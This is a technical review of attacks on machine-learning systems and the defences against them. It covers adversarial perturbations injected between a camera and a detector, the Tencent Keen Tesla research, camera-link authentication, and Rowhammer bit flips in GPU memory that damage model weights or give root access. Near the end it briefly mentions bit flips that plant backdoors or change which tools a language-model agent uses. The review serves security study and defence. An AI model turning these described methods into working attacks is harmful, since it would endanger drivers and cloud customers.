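An intruder who has to prepare everything in advance may have a better reason to use a small perturbation. Suppose someone has a few minutes alone with a car and fits a simple device, one that cannot interpret the scene, to the camera cable, hoping the car will later miss a stop sign. If the device plays a recording of an empty road, the pictures will not match the bends the car has to follow, and the car will probably fail long before it reaches the sign. A universal perturbation added to each live frame could leave the road visible and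 affect only the detection of signs. The cable attack by Wu and colleagues may be a real case of this. A more capable device could find the signs itself and paint them out, so the perturbation has an advantage only while such a device is too large, slow or expensive.

### Attackers who are being watched

A person or a second program may see the same input as the model. At a depot, for example, a model might read number plates and open the gate to registered vehicles. An attacker in an unregistered van has tapped the camera cable. He can send the model an old picture of a registered lorry, or perturb the live picture so that the model misreads the van's plate. If he sends the old picture, a guard who sees the same pictures on a monitor might notice a lorry on the screen and a van outside.

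In an invented example, getting in is worth 100 to the attacker, replacement costs him 1 and perturbation costs 5. The guard notices replacement 30 per cent of the time and perturbation 5 per cent of the time. An attack earns nothing if the guard notices it and succeeds otherwise.

| | Replace the picture | Perturb the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watching | 100 × 0.70 − 1 = 69 | 100 × 0.95 − 5 = 90 |
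| Nobody watching | 100 − 1 = 99 | 100 − 5 = 95 |

With a guard the attacker perturbs, and without one he replaces. More generally, if V is the value of success, he should perturb when

V × (detection rate of replacement − detection rate of perturbation) > extra cost of perturbation.

Here the extra cost is 4, so a difference of more than four percentage points between the detection rates is enough to change his choice. The more valuable the target, the smaller the difference has to be. The premise that attackers take the cheaper route still holds if the cost includes the risk of failure.

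In the same example, if the model is robust and resists all such perturbations, the attacker at the guarded gate has to use replacement and expects 69 instead of 90. If nobody is watching, he expects 99 whether the model is robust or not. The robust model's value to the defender thus depends on a guard who has nothing to do with machine learning. The example also favours perturbation by assuming that it always fools an ordinary model. If it worked less than about 78 per cent of the time, the attacker would do better with replacement even at the guarded gate.

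Robust training may also increase errors on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a comparison in which one robustly trained model made more errors than an ordinary model when nobody was attacking. It was the better choice only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. In general, they thought that more errors on ordinary inputs should count as a loss of security. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in part. He thought that the number of errors often matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models, and adversarial perturbations can have all of these properties.

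Whether a guard watching the monitor gives the attacker a reason to use perturbations depends on what the guard is looking for. If the camera watches for burglars, faint noise may hide a burglar from the model, but the guard can still see him on the monitor. A recording of an empty corridor hides him from both. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a checkpoint with face recognition and a guard, where an impostor would prefer a convincing mask, which fools both, to patterned glasses that fool only the software. Perturbations are attractive mainly when the true scene looks innocent to a person and the attacker needs to fool only the model.

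*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) describes a hypothetical case of this kind. An insurer requires a model to confirm each diagnosis from an image, and a dishonest doctor adds noise to the images so that the model approves unnecessary procedures. The doctor could instead submit an image of another patient's tumour, but noise is the better choice if the insurer might compare the image with the patient or notice that it has seen the image before. The paper also describes an eye doctor who sticks a patterned patch on the camera lens so that he doesn't have to alter any image inside the computer system.

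Monitoring can also constrain people with access to the code. *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020) considers a disgruntled member of a development team who wants the system to give a wrong answer to one particular input. The owner checks the system on test inputs that the attacker has never seen, so a general change in its behaviour would probably expose him. In the harder version of the problem, he can alter only one element of the network. An extra line of code that recognised the chosen input would have the same effect, but his colleagues might find it when reading the code.

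### Protected outputs

Overwriting the model's output takes the least work of any attack if the next component accepts whatever it receives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* gives some idea of the difference, based on tests on small robot cars that an attacker had already compromised. Overwriting the output added 2.1 per cent to the processing time of each frame. An iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, computed on the car, added 3,360 per cent and cut the frame rate by more than two thirds. An attacker could avoid most of that computation by preparing a universal perturbation in advance, so the comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of using perturbations.

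The steering results are less clear. The average deviation was 0.72 for overwriting and 0.42 for the iterative perturbation, but the overwriting results varied so much over ten runs that the 95 per cent confidence interval for their average is 0.23 to 1.22. Nguyen, Lee and Husain, who ran the tests, warn against using their results to rank the attacks by severity.

They suggest that the controller should authenticate the commands it receives by verifying that they come from the right source. This would stop an attacker who controls only the connection between the model and the controller. It wouldn't necessarily make perturbations useful, because an attacker might still be able to replace the camera pictures. He has a reason to perturb the input only if something also prevents or reveals its replacement. If he controls the computer that issues the commands, he may be able to issue false ones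 that pass the check.

Tencent Keen Security Lab, a security research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, encountered such protections on a Tesla Model S. Its *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) begins with root access, meaning full control of the operating system, on the computer that runs the car's driver assistance. Even then, the researchers could not just send forged steering commands, because each command carried a timestamp and a counter, and the car had a second, redundant data connection. They instead inserted their own code into the program that composed the commands, so that their steering angles went out with valid timestamps and counters.

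They could then steer the car with a gamepad connected to a phone. This worked at high speed with adaptive cruise control on, but only up to about 8 kilometres an hour just after a driver had shifted from reverse to drive. Replacing the output did not require fooling a model, but it took considerable skill, so it is not always as easy as the redundancy argument suggests.

### Control of one car, attacks on others

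The same researchers, at Tencent Keen Security Lab, also misled the neural network that the Tesla used to decide from a camera picture whether its windscreen was wet. On their test car, they intercepted the picture on its way to the network and replaced it with altered versions. An automated search, starting from 50 random noise patterns, raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82 with hardly any visible change to the picture, and the wipers started. The perturbation was unnecessary for attacking that car, because someone who can swap the picture and read the score inside the computer has easier ways to run the wipers.

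The work was more useful as research. The team then developed a pattern that set off the wipers when shown on a television screen in view of the camera, without breaking into the target car. They did the same with lane markings. Hiding a real marking took patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably have noticed them, but creating a false one took only a few small stickers on the road at a junction. The software detected the stickers as the continuation of a lane, and the car, steering itself, followed them towards the lane for oncoming traffic.

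The redundancy argument applies to one target at a time. An attacker may have full control of his own car but only be able to influence the inputs to other people's. If all the cars run the same model, what he learns from his own may work on the others. In its 2018.24 software release, Tesla fixed the flaw that had given the researchers root access, but that fix alone would not have stopped a car from following the stickers.

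Papers on attacks from outside now often state this limit explicitly. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker may know the parameters of the target's vision model, for instance because the model is public, but cannot change the car's code, its configuration or the data from its other sensors. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) lets the attacker put a camouflage pattern on his own vehicle but rules out any intrusion into the victim's. These limits answer the redundancy argument, but not Gilmer and colleagues' broader question. One aim of the camouflage is to make the car behind brake because its software wrongly detects that the attacker is cutting in. The attacker could get the same result by actually cutting in, although he would find that harder to deny.

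## Perturbations injected between the camera and the model

Wu and colleagues built a working version of the device on the car's cable. A single-board computer sits between a USB camera and the computer that runs an object detector. It reads each frame, adds a fixed pattern and passes the result on. It appears to the detector's computer as an ordinary camera, so nothing on that computer has to change.

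The device on the camera's cable was meant to avoid the drawbacks of the two usual methods. A printed pattern weakens when the camera sees it from a new angle, and the attacker can change it only by printing another. Editing pixels inside the computer is exact but normally requires breaking into the operating system. The device gives exact control of the pixels without that break-in, although someone has to install it.

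### How the pattern creates false objects

The target was YOLO, a family of object detectors fast enough for live video. For each picture, YOLO produces thousands of candidate boxes, each with a position, a size, a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each kind of object. Post-processing discards candidates with low confidence and removes overlapping duplicates. An attacker can therefore make YOLO report objects that aren't there by raising the confidence of candidates that post-processing would otherwise discard.

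To do this with one pattern for all frames, Wu and colleagues searched for the universal perturbation that maximises

L = Σ σ(cᵢ) σ(pᵢ) / Σ [σ(wᵢ) σ(hᵢ)]²

For candidate box i, c is the confidence, p the class probabilities, w the width and h the height, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The numerator grows as the detector's confidence that its candidates are objects rises. The denominator shrinks as the boxes get smaller, which presumably helps because small boxes overlap less, so more of them survive the removal of duplicates. Minimising L instead of maximising it makes boxes disappear.

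At each iteration, the search moves every value in the pattern slightly in the direction that raises L, then trims the pattern so that no pixel value changes by more than ε = 8. Wu and colleagues also shrank the step size by 2 per cent each time, which stopped the false boxes from jumping about between iterations as they did with a constant step size.

They tested the pattern on video from CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded 30 seconds at 10 frames a second on each of seven maps, which included city streets and motorways in different light and weather. They computed the pattern from the first map alone and added it to the video from all seven. The table compares the results after 100 steps with those of TOG, an earlier attack, under the same bound. The last two columns give the share of boxes that matched the detector's output on the clean video.

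| Map | Boxes per frame, Wu and colleagues | Boxes per frame, TOG | Unchanged boxes, Wu and colleagues | Unchanged boxes, TOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 346 | 2.7 | 0.1% | 43% |
| 2 | 64 | 1.6 | 1.5% | 84% |
| 3 | 25 | 2.2 | 11% | 87% |
| 4 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.3% | 65% |
| 5 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 76% |
| 6 | 67 | 3.2 | 1.5% | 97% |
| 7 | 35 | 0.7 | 1.0% | 77% |

The figure of 346 comes from the same video that produced the pattern, so the other six rows better indicate what a device would do on a new road. In those rows, the pattern still filled the scene with objects that did not exist, but it did not necessarily hide the real ones. On the third map, 11 per cent of 25 boxes is nearly three, so the detector was probably still finding real objects among the false ones. TOG used a different loss, a different starting point and a constant step, and the table cannot show which of these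 differences made it so much weaker.

Wu and colleagues also computed a fresh perturbation for each frame by taking a single step from the previous frame's pattern. This method ran at 12.44 frames a second, fast enough for the simulator's video but not for a camera that records 30 frames a second. It needed a desktop graphics card, which is too big to hide on a camera cable, so a small device would have to use the universal pattern.

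Wu and colleagues demonstrated the hardware, but all these measurements come from recorded simulator video and test only the perturbation pattern. They also don't show how a real or simulated car would react to the false boxes. A controller might brake hard for 64 phantom objects, or it might discard them because they match nothing in the data from its other sensors.

### What the attacker needs to know and touch

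According to Wu and colleagues, the operating system that runs a detector is usually well protected, while sensors are exposed to the environment because they have to collect data from it. The lens is exposed, but the cable normally runs inside a housing. Their argument is stronger for a camera on a car's bumper or a robot's mast than for one behind a locked windscreen. The operating system isn't always well protected, as Tencent Keen Security Lab showed when it gained root access to a Tesla.

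Wu and colleagues also claimed that the attack assumes no access to the detection system. During the attack, this is correct in the narrow sense that the device never logs in to the detector's computer. But the attacker must already have the model's parameters, because the search uses gradients. Getting them is easy for a public YOLO model and much harder for a carmaker's private one. An attacker without them would need a pattern that transfers from a substitute model, but Wu and colleagues measured transfer between maps, not between detectors.

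The attacker also has to reach the cable, so this is system control, however exposed the camera may be.

### Why not send a false picture?

A device that can impersonate the camera can send any image, so the redundancy argument applies to it directly. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) describes how easy this substitution is on phones and other devices with built-in cameras. Their sensors usually send pixels to the processor over CSI-2, a standard connection that in its basic form neither encrypts the data nor checks its source. Commercially available adapters convert ordinary video into a CSI-2 signal, so an attacker can feed entirely fabricated video into a genuine phone without knowing anything about any model.

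An attacker can also replace only part of a frame. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) considers an attacker who injects a picture of a stop sign or a red light into the frames that a camera sends over the car's internal network. The car stops because its driver-assistance software correctly recognises the injected sign or light. This has much the same effect as a flood of false bounding boxes, and it works against any competent detector.

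*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports tests on small robot cars. Substituting synthetic road images changed the steering by 0.34 on average, and the iterative perturbation changed it by 0.42. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, so the results give little reason to prefer the perturbation. The perturbation was also not especially faint. Its bound was 1 in the model's internal units, which is about 57 on the usual 0 to 255 scale and seven times the bound that Wu and colleagues used.

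Their own pattern has the clear advantage that a driver or remote operator looking at the picture would probably notice nothing. The live view of the road also remains available to any other software that uses the camera. However, a program can very easily detect a sudden jump to 64 objects, even if each pixel has barely changed. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would do better to make one real object vanish, but the published table covers only the creation of false ones.

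Some attackers between the camera and the model can disturb the signal but cannot replace the image with one they choose. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, studied radio interference with the wires that carry pixels from the sensor to the processor, which act as unintended antennas. The interference corrupts some pixels and destroys whole rows, leaving noisy dots and strips of false colour. In earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, such interference sometimes cut the performance of vision software by more than half, and equipment that met the usual standards for accidental interference was still vulnerable. In their own tests, however, the antenna was only 5 to 20 centimetres from the target.

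*CamPI* goes further and computes the interference. The attacker injects a signal into the camera's power supply, which produces stripes in the picture, and an optimiser chooses the signal so that the stripes fool a classifier. An adversarial perturbation is useful here because the attacker can only add stripes, and random ones would waste most of his limited influence. The attack also needs no visible patch or projector in the scene.

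### Perturbations added inside the accelerator

*Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) reverses the assumption made by Wu and colleagues. It assumes that the camera and its connection are clean and protected, but that malware with root access is already running on the computer. The malware adds a universal perturbation to the picture just before it enters the accelerator, a chip built for the multiplications and additions that neural networks need.

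The attack depends on a simple property of convolution, the operation in a network's first layer, which multiplies pixel values by the weights of a filter and adds the results. For a filter f, a picture x and a pattern δ,

f ∗ (x + δ) = f ∗ x + f ∗ δ.

With a weight of 2, a pixel value of 100 and a change of 3, 2 × (100 + 3) and 2 × 100 + 2 × 3 both equal 206. The malware can therefore place rows of the pattern between the rows of the picture, instead of adding the pattern to the picture, and adjust the convolution so that each weight is applied to both. The accelerator's normal arithmetic then produces the same result as the perturbed picture would. The first layer needs up to twice as many multiplications, and the later layers run as usual.

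Sadi and colleagues tested a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image, on four classifiers. It changed the labels of 84 to 91 per cent of 50,000 test photographs, depending on the classifier. They limited the pattern to 5 per cent of the pictures' maximum value and did not need the parameters of the classifier under attack. Random noise of the same strength hardly affected accuracy. They added the pattern in ordinary software, so these rates are evidence about universal perturbations and not about the delivery method. Their separate simulation of a processor and accelerator is evidence that altered code could add the pattern.

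They stressed that the attack bypasses filters that look for adversarial noise at the input, because the picture is still clean when they inspect it. This holds if the filter runs earlier and elsewhere. If the filter is a neural network that uses the same altered code on the same accelerator, the malware may also add the pattern to the filter's input, which would give the filter some chance of detecting it.

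Sadi and colleagues' reasons for using such an elaborate method are less convincing. They wanted to avoid about 150,000 additions per picture on the main processor, which they thought might raise an alarm. But a modern processor can do that many additions in well under a millisecond, and they did not identify a monitor that would detect them. They also pointed out that the pattern is small, about 74 kilobytes, and easy to hide. But malware with root access could blank the picture or overwrite the label without storing any pattern. It would need the perturbation only if something else checked for those cruder changes, such as a second program that compared the picture in memory with the camera's original, and they did not propose such a check.

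### Authenticating the camera

An authenticated link would stop the device that Wu and colleagues built. When the system starts, the camera and the processor authenticate each other and establish a secret key. For each frame or part of a frame, the camera uses the key to compute a short tag from the pixel values and a counter, and the processor recomputes the tag to check it. Without the key, a device between them cannot produce a valid tag for a frame it has changed. The counter prevents it from replaying an old frame with its old tag.

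Many camera links carry a cyclic redundancy check, a number computed from the data that reveals accidental damage. Computing it requires no secret, so an attacker who alters a frame can replace the number with the correct one for the altered frame, and the check will not detect the change.

The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind CSI-2, added authentication in version 2.0 of its camera extensions in April 2024, according to its *MIPI CSE*. One option computes only authentication tags and suits sensors with little computing capacity, and another also allows encryption. The specification that protects commands sent from the processor back to the camera came later, in December 2025, according to the group's *What's New in MIPI Security*. These standards apply to CSI-2, so they would not have protected the USB camera in the demonstration.

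Products are following slowly. The image-sensor maker OmniVision announced a car sensor that supports the 2024 standard, with samples due in November 2025 and mass production in the last quarter of 2026. Telematics Wire reports that Sony's IMX828 car sensor offers tamper detection and secure communication as optional features. Carmakers usually choose components years before a model goes on sale, so most cars on the road probably still accept unauthenticated pictures.

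The MIPI standard also lets a manufacturer choose which parts of each frame to protect, to save computing time and power and reduce heat. If tags cover only the middle of the picture, where most traffic appears, an attacker on the cable can no longer substitute a complete false scene but can still put an adversarial pattern in the unprotected border. That pattern may affect what the detector finds in the middle. Partial authentication could therefore restrict attackers in a way that makes perturbations useful to them.

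Where the protection starts and ends also matters. Matheus and Zerna (2023), in *Comprehensive Security Framework of ASA*, compare protection between the communication chips at either end of a cable with protection all the way from the sensor to the processor. With four cameras that each feed two processors, the first needs four secure relationships and the second needs eight. Matheus, of BMW, and Zerna, of the chip company Aviva Links, prefer the first because it is simpler and does not tie the sensor's maker to the processor's. Protection between the communication chips would defeat a device spliced into the cable, but not one fitted inside the camera housing between the sensor and the communication chip.

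Authentication keys create a security problem when a camera is replaced. Matheus and Zerna note that cameras sit on the outside of a car and often need replacing after accidents, and they want authentication to exclude stolen and counterfeit parts. A garage therefore needs a way to pair a new camera with the car, and anyone who can misuse that procedure can install a camera that the car will accept.

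Authentication does not fully protect against interference either. If radio noise corrupts pixels on the way to the processor, the authentication tags will not match and the processor will reject the frames. The attacker can no longer plant a false object but can still deprive the car of its camera, so the car must be able to operate safely without it. Interference through the power supply is worse if it distorts the image before the camera computes the tag, because the camera will then authenticate the distorted image.

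### Signs of tampering

A seal over the connector would show an inspector that someone had opened it. Seals are cheap, and they suit the device on the cable because it has to stay in place to work. But a seal only helps if someone inspects it, and a dishonest mechanic may be authorized to break it.

Radio interference leaves no mark on the car, so the evidence has to come from the signal. Zhang and colleagues found some in the optically black pixels, which many sensors already have. These pixels are shielded from light, and the sensor uses them to measure its own background noise. Interference during readout raises their values as well as those of the visible pixels, so a value above a threshold θ suggests an attack. If the interference adds δ to the black pixels, the attacker escapes detection over r rows with probability

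N(θ − δ)ʳ,

where N(t) is the probability that ordinary noise stays at or below t. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of escaping in one row has about a 0.5 per cent chance over 50, provided that the rows are roughly independent. In the best case, the error rate was 2.7 per cent for both missed attacks and false alarms. If that applied to single frames at 30 a second, there would be around 49 false alarms a minute, so a car would have to wait for several suspicious frames before reacting.

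The method relies on the attacker being imprecise. A digital device on the cable could leave the black pixels alone and change only the visible ones.

*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* proposes a more active check, in which the receiver keeps changing the width of the frames it requests by a few pixels. If the attacker injects a stop sign prepared for a different width, its rows no longer line up. The distortion reveals the attack, and the car often doesn't stop for the sign. An attacker's device that relays every frame could measure the new width and adjust, so the defence is better suited to stopping an attacker who injects data from elsewhere on the network.

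### Suppliers and robust models

Wu and colleagues noted that a manufacturer could build the perturbation into the camera. *SenTrojan* (2026) examines this kind of threat, in which someone alters a sensor's hardware so that it falsifies its output when a trigger appears. The trigger may be a signal pattern recognised by extra circuitry, or a physical effect that the sensor already responds to. Such a camera could hold a genuine key and attach a valid tag to every false frame. The buyer has to rely on inspecting the design, controlling the supply chain and testing samples, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger may see only normal pictures.

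Accelerators pose the same problem. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, in a commercial accelerator from Xilinx. The Trojan adds a backdoor to a model as it runs. The stored model file does not change, so a checksum of the file cannot detect the backdoor. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits the attack between a slightly altered model and a Trojan in the chip. The model seems clean until it runs on the compromised hardware. If a carmaker tests the model on its own computers and the chip with its own programs, both could pass, which is a good reason to test the model on the chip as well.

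To guard against the malware that Sadi and colleagues imagined, the computer could verify the code that prepares data for the accelerator before running it, and keep other programs from changing that code afterwards. Authentication at the camera would not help, because the malware adds the perturbation after the processor has accepted the frame.

A detector trained to resist all changes of up to 8 in a pixel value should withstand the pattern that Wu and colleagues used, whether it comes from the cable or from malware near the accelerator. But the hardware doesn't enforce that limit, so the owner of the device could change pixel values by 30 or paste in a stop sign. An authenticated link would prevent all of these attacks on the cable.

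Training looks more useful against the stripes in *CamPI*. Physics limits which stripes the attacker can add, and the designer can measure those limits and include realistic stripes in the training pictures. Filtering the power supply is the obvious hardware fix, but if a camera is already in service, replacing the model may be easier than changing the wiring.

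## Bit flips in the memory that holds the model

An attacker can also change the model while it sits in memory, without touching the camera or its pictures. The parameters of a neural network are mostly weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. If one of them changes after the model has loaded, the network may give wrong answers to ordinary pictures. A robustness guarantee does not cover this, because it applies to changes in the input x with the parameters θ held fixed. A checksum of the stored file won't reveal the change, just as it won't reveal a hardware Trojan in the accelerator.

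The best-studied way to cause such changes is Rowhammer, a flaw in common memory chips. These chips store each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row at least 15 times a second. Reading one row over and over makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. An attacker can therefore flip bits in the victim's memory without permission to write to it, using only a program that reads its own memory very fast. Chip makers have added circuits that detect rows in heavy use and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

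### What one bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The weight 0.15625 equals 1.25 × 2⁻³. The format adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, so −3 becomes 12, or 01100 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits turns 12 into 28, which stands for an exponent of 13, so the weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹³, or 10,240.

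| | Sign, exponent, fraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 01100 0100000000 | 0.15625 |
| Last fraction bit flipped | 0 01100 0100000001 | 0.15637 |
| First exponent bit flipped | 0 11100 0100000000 | 10,240 |

Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, and the first exponent bit of any such weight is 0. Flipping it to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 65,536. The result can far exceed everything else that the next layer adds up, so the network gives much the same answer whatever the picture shows.

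Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how common such weak points are by flipping bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could remove more than a tenth of the model's accuracy, and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of weights in a typical model were vulnerable. Whether a weight is vulnerable depends largely on its sign, because most of the networks set negative sums to zero, which limits the damage when a flip makes a weight hugely negative. In a small digit classifier that let negative values through, 99 per cent of weights were vulnerable, compared with 50 per cent in the standard version.

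### GPUHammer

Hong and colleagues simulated their bit flips, but in *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced real ones on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48-gigabyte GDDR6 workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. In their scenario, the attacker and the victim are customers who take turns on the same GPU, and both keep data in its memory between turns. Error correction, an optional memory protection, was switched off.

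Lin and colleagues searched four banks, which are separate blocks of memory rows, for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip. They found none on an RTX 3080 or an A100, and could not determine why. They used four of the eight flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The table shows the results for one flip that changed the first exponent bit.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in percentage points |
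|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.56 |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.14 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.18 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.12 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88 |

Each classifier lost more than 99 per cent of its accuracy in relative terms, which left it no better than guessing among its 1,000 labels. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, each of which placed a different weight on the weak cell, but on average eight attempts were enough.

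The damage also depended on which bits happened to flip. Another of the four flips hit the same exponent bit and did similar damage, but the other two hit fraction bits and lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. None of the eight flips could hit the first exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the same attack did little damage to models stored in that format.

In July 2025, NVIDIA urged customers to enable system-level error-correcting code (ECC) (The Hacker News, 2025). ECC stores extra check bits with each block of data, which let the memory controller correct any one flipped bit in a block and detect any two. AMD also relies on ECC for cards with GDDR6 memory, according to its notice *GPUHammer* (2025). Owners may still leave ECC off because, on the A6000, it takes up about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent.

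### Control of the whole machine

GPU memory also holds page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. A program cannot reach a location that its tables do not list, so the tables keep programs out of each other's memory. If an attacker flips the right bit in an entry of his own tables, that entry can point to another page table. He can then rewrite that table and give himself access to anything in the GPU's memory. Three groups demonstrated this in 2026.

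In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found nearly every A6000 among them vulnerable. They caused an average of 129 flips per memory bank, compared with two in the original attack, and gained read and write access from the GPU to all of the host computer's main memory. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues gained similar access and found over 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), both attacks fail if the computer's IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, is on. Many computers come with it off.

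Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, also got past the IOMMU. The GPU's driver, which runs with high privileges on the main processor, trusted some data that the GPU has to be able to write. By corrupting that data, they made the driver overwrite memory belonging to the operating system's kernel, which gave an ordinary program root access. The attack also works on a machine with only one user, so any program that can use the GPU is a potential threat. Google paid them a $600 bounty, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing notice.

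ECC was off in all three attacks, and turning it on would have stopped them. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found a much more intense way of hammering. With ECC off, they got about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same protected block. They counted 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two triple flips, which it can miss or "correct" to a wrong value.

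With ECC on, the researchers caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset the GPU. They estimated that this would cause about five and a half hours of downtime a day in a cloud. They also gained root access. A triple flip allowed this even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU never detected the error. With a double flip, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, which was long enough to gain root access if the IOMMU was off. Finding suitable bits took about four days, but gaining control of the GPU's memory then took less than two minutes.

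The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC enabled. Lin and colleagues showed this only on the A6000, because they rented the others from a cloud company that did not let them enable ECC. They found no flips on the newer cards they tried, or on the ones with other types of memory.

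NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, summarised NVIDIA's advice for its member institutions. The advice is to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, and review who shares each GPU. NVIDIA no longer treats ECC as sufficient, and a driver update cannot fully fix a hardware flaw.

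### Model damage and machine damage

All these attacks are a matter for system security under the access test described earlier, because the attacker changes memory he has no right to change. GPUBreach strengthens the case because it also ruined classifiers without changing any weights. It altered one branch in an NVIDIA library that performs the multiplications for many models, and accuracy fell from as much as 80 per cent to zero. No change to the model's design or training would have helped. The redundancy argument also applies in full to an attacker with root access, who can overwrite the model's output.

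The attacker in GPUHammer had much less control. With eight bit flips in places he did not choose, he could not have replaced the model or controlled its answers. The damage he could do depended on how the weights were stored and how the network handled very large numbers, both of which machine-learning engineers decide.

Questions about the model matter even more when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. A random flip in an exponent sabotages the model, and the owner will probably notice quickly. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites research in which one well-chosen flip planted a hidden backdoor, and other work in which flips changed which tools a language-model agent used. Attackers can find such bits by computing gradients with respect to the weights, much as they find adversarial perturbations by computing gradients with respect to the pixels.

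An attacker who can flip one bit on a vulnerable GPU would usually do better to target a page table, since changing it gives access to every weight at once. Flipping bits in individual weights makes most sense for an attacker who cannot get a page table placed in a memory cell that flips easily. Networks that lose accuracy only gradually as bits flip would be useful even without attackers, because cosmic rays and unstable voltage also flip bits.

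### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it protects | Measured or likely cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Everything in GPU memory | 6.5% of memory, programs 3–10% slower | Double and triple flips |
| Separate memory for each customer | Other customers' data | Less sharing of GPUs | A customer's own programs can still seek root access |
| Checksums of weights in memory | Weights | An extra reading of the weights per check | Altered code and page tables |
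| Rotated weights (Liu and Chen) | Most weights of a language model | 0.1–0.6% more storage, 5–14% slower on prompts, 0.5–10% slower on output | Other parameters, code and page tables |

Cloud companies can isolate customers by dividing a server GPU's memory into fixed partitions or by giving each customer a whole GPU. Both methods stop the attack in GPUHammer, which needs the attacker's and the victim's data in the same memory bank. However, a customer who rents a whole A6000 could still gain root access to the host.

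A checksum of the weights has to run repeatedly on the copy in memory. As a rough estimate, an A6000 can read about 768 gigabytes a second, so reading a 16-gigabyte language model once takes about 21 milliseconds. Checking once a minute would add almost no overhead, but a damaged model might answer questions for nearly a minute before a check detected the damage. Checking before every generated word would roughly double the memory traffic, because the model already reads its weights about once per word.

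When a detector raises an alarm, someone also has to reload the model. *SANAI* (2026) describes an alternative that hides error-correcting bits in the weights, so that the system can repair them without extra memory or retraining. *BARE-AI* (2026) monitors the chip's built-in performance counters instead of inspecting the weights, and reports detection rates of up to 98 per cent on vision models.

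Engineers can also limit the damage a flip does. Hong and colleagues capped the values that pass between the layers of AlexNet at 6, and the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47 to 3 per cent. Storing weights with less precision reduced the share in digit classifiers from about 50 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent. But these changes often require retraining the model from scratch, which is a serious obstacle for a large language model.

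Low precision is not enough for language models either. Liu and Chen flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. These have no exponent, so a single flip cannot multiply a weight by 65,536. Most of the 500 trials did little harm, but in 26 of them the model's predictions collapsed. In the cases that they traced, single flips could reproduce the collapse, and the damaged weights all multiplied the same internal signal. This signal reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The error from a damaged weight is

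change in output = signal × change in weight,

so the same flip did about 30 times as much harm there as in most other places.

Their remedy spreads the large signal over many weights. If X holds the signals and W the weights, they choose a rotation Q, for which QQᵀ leaves everything unchanged, and replace XW with

(XQ)(QᵀW).

The result is the same apart from rounding. In the simplest case, the rotation turns a pair of signals (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). A value of 6 spread evenly over 768 signals becomes about 0.22 in each, close to the ordinary level. In 1,000 trials with random flips, none of the tested models collapsed. An attacker who knew the defence had to change thousands of bits to reproduce one of the original single-bit failures.

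An attacker could not have come close to making thousands of chosen changes with the eight flips in GPUHammer. The much higher flip rates in GPUThor make that gap less reassuring, although those flips also occur only at weak cells, and the attacker would need the right ones. Liu and Chen tested only flips in the weights of the model's main layers, but a flip in one of the scale factors that convert the 8-bit integers back to ordinary numbers can change a whole group of weights at once.

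## When the model fails but the system does not, and the reverse

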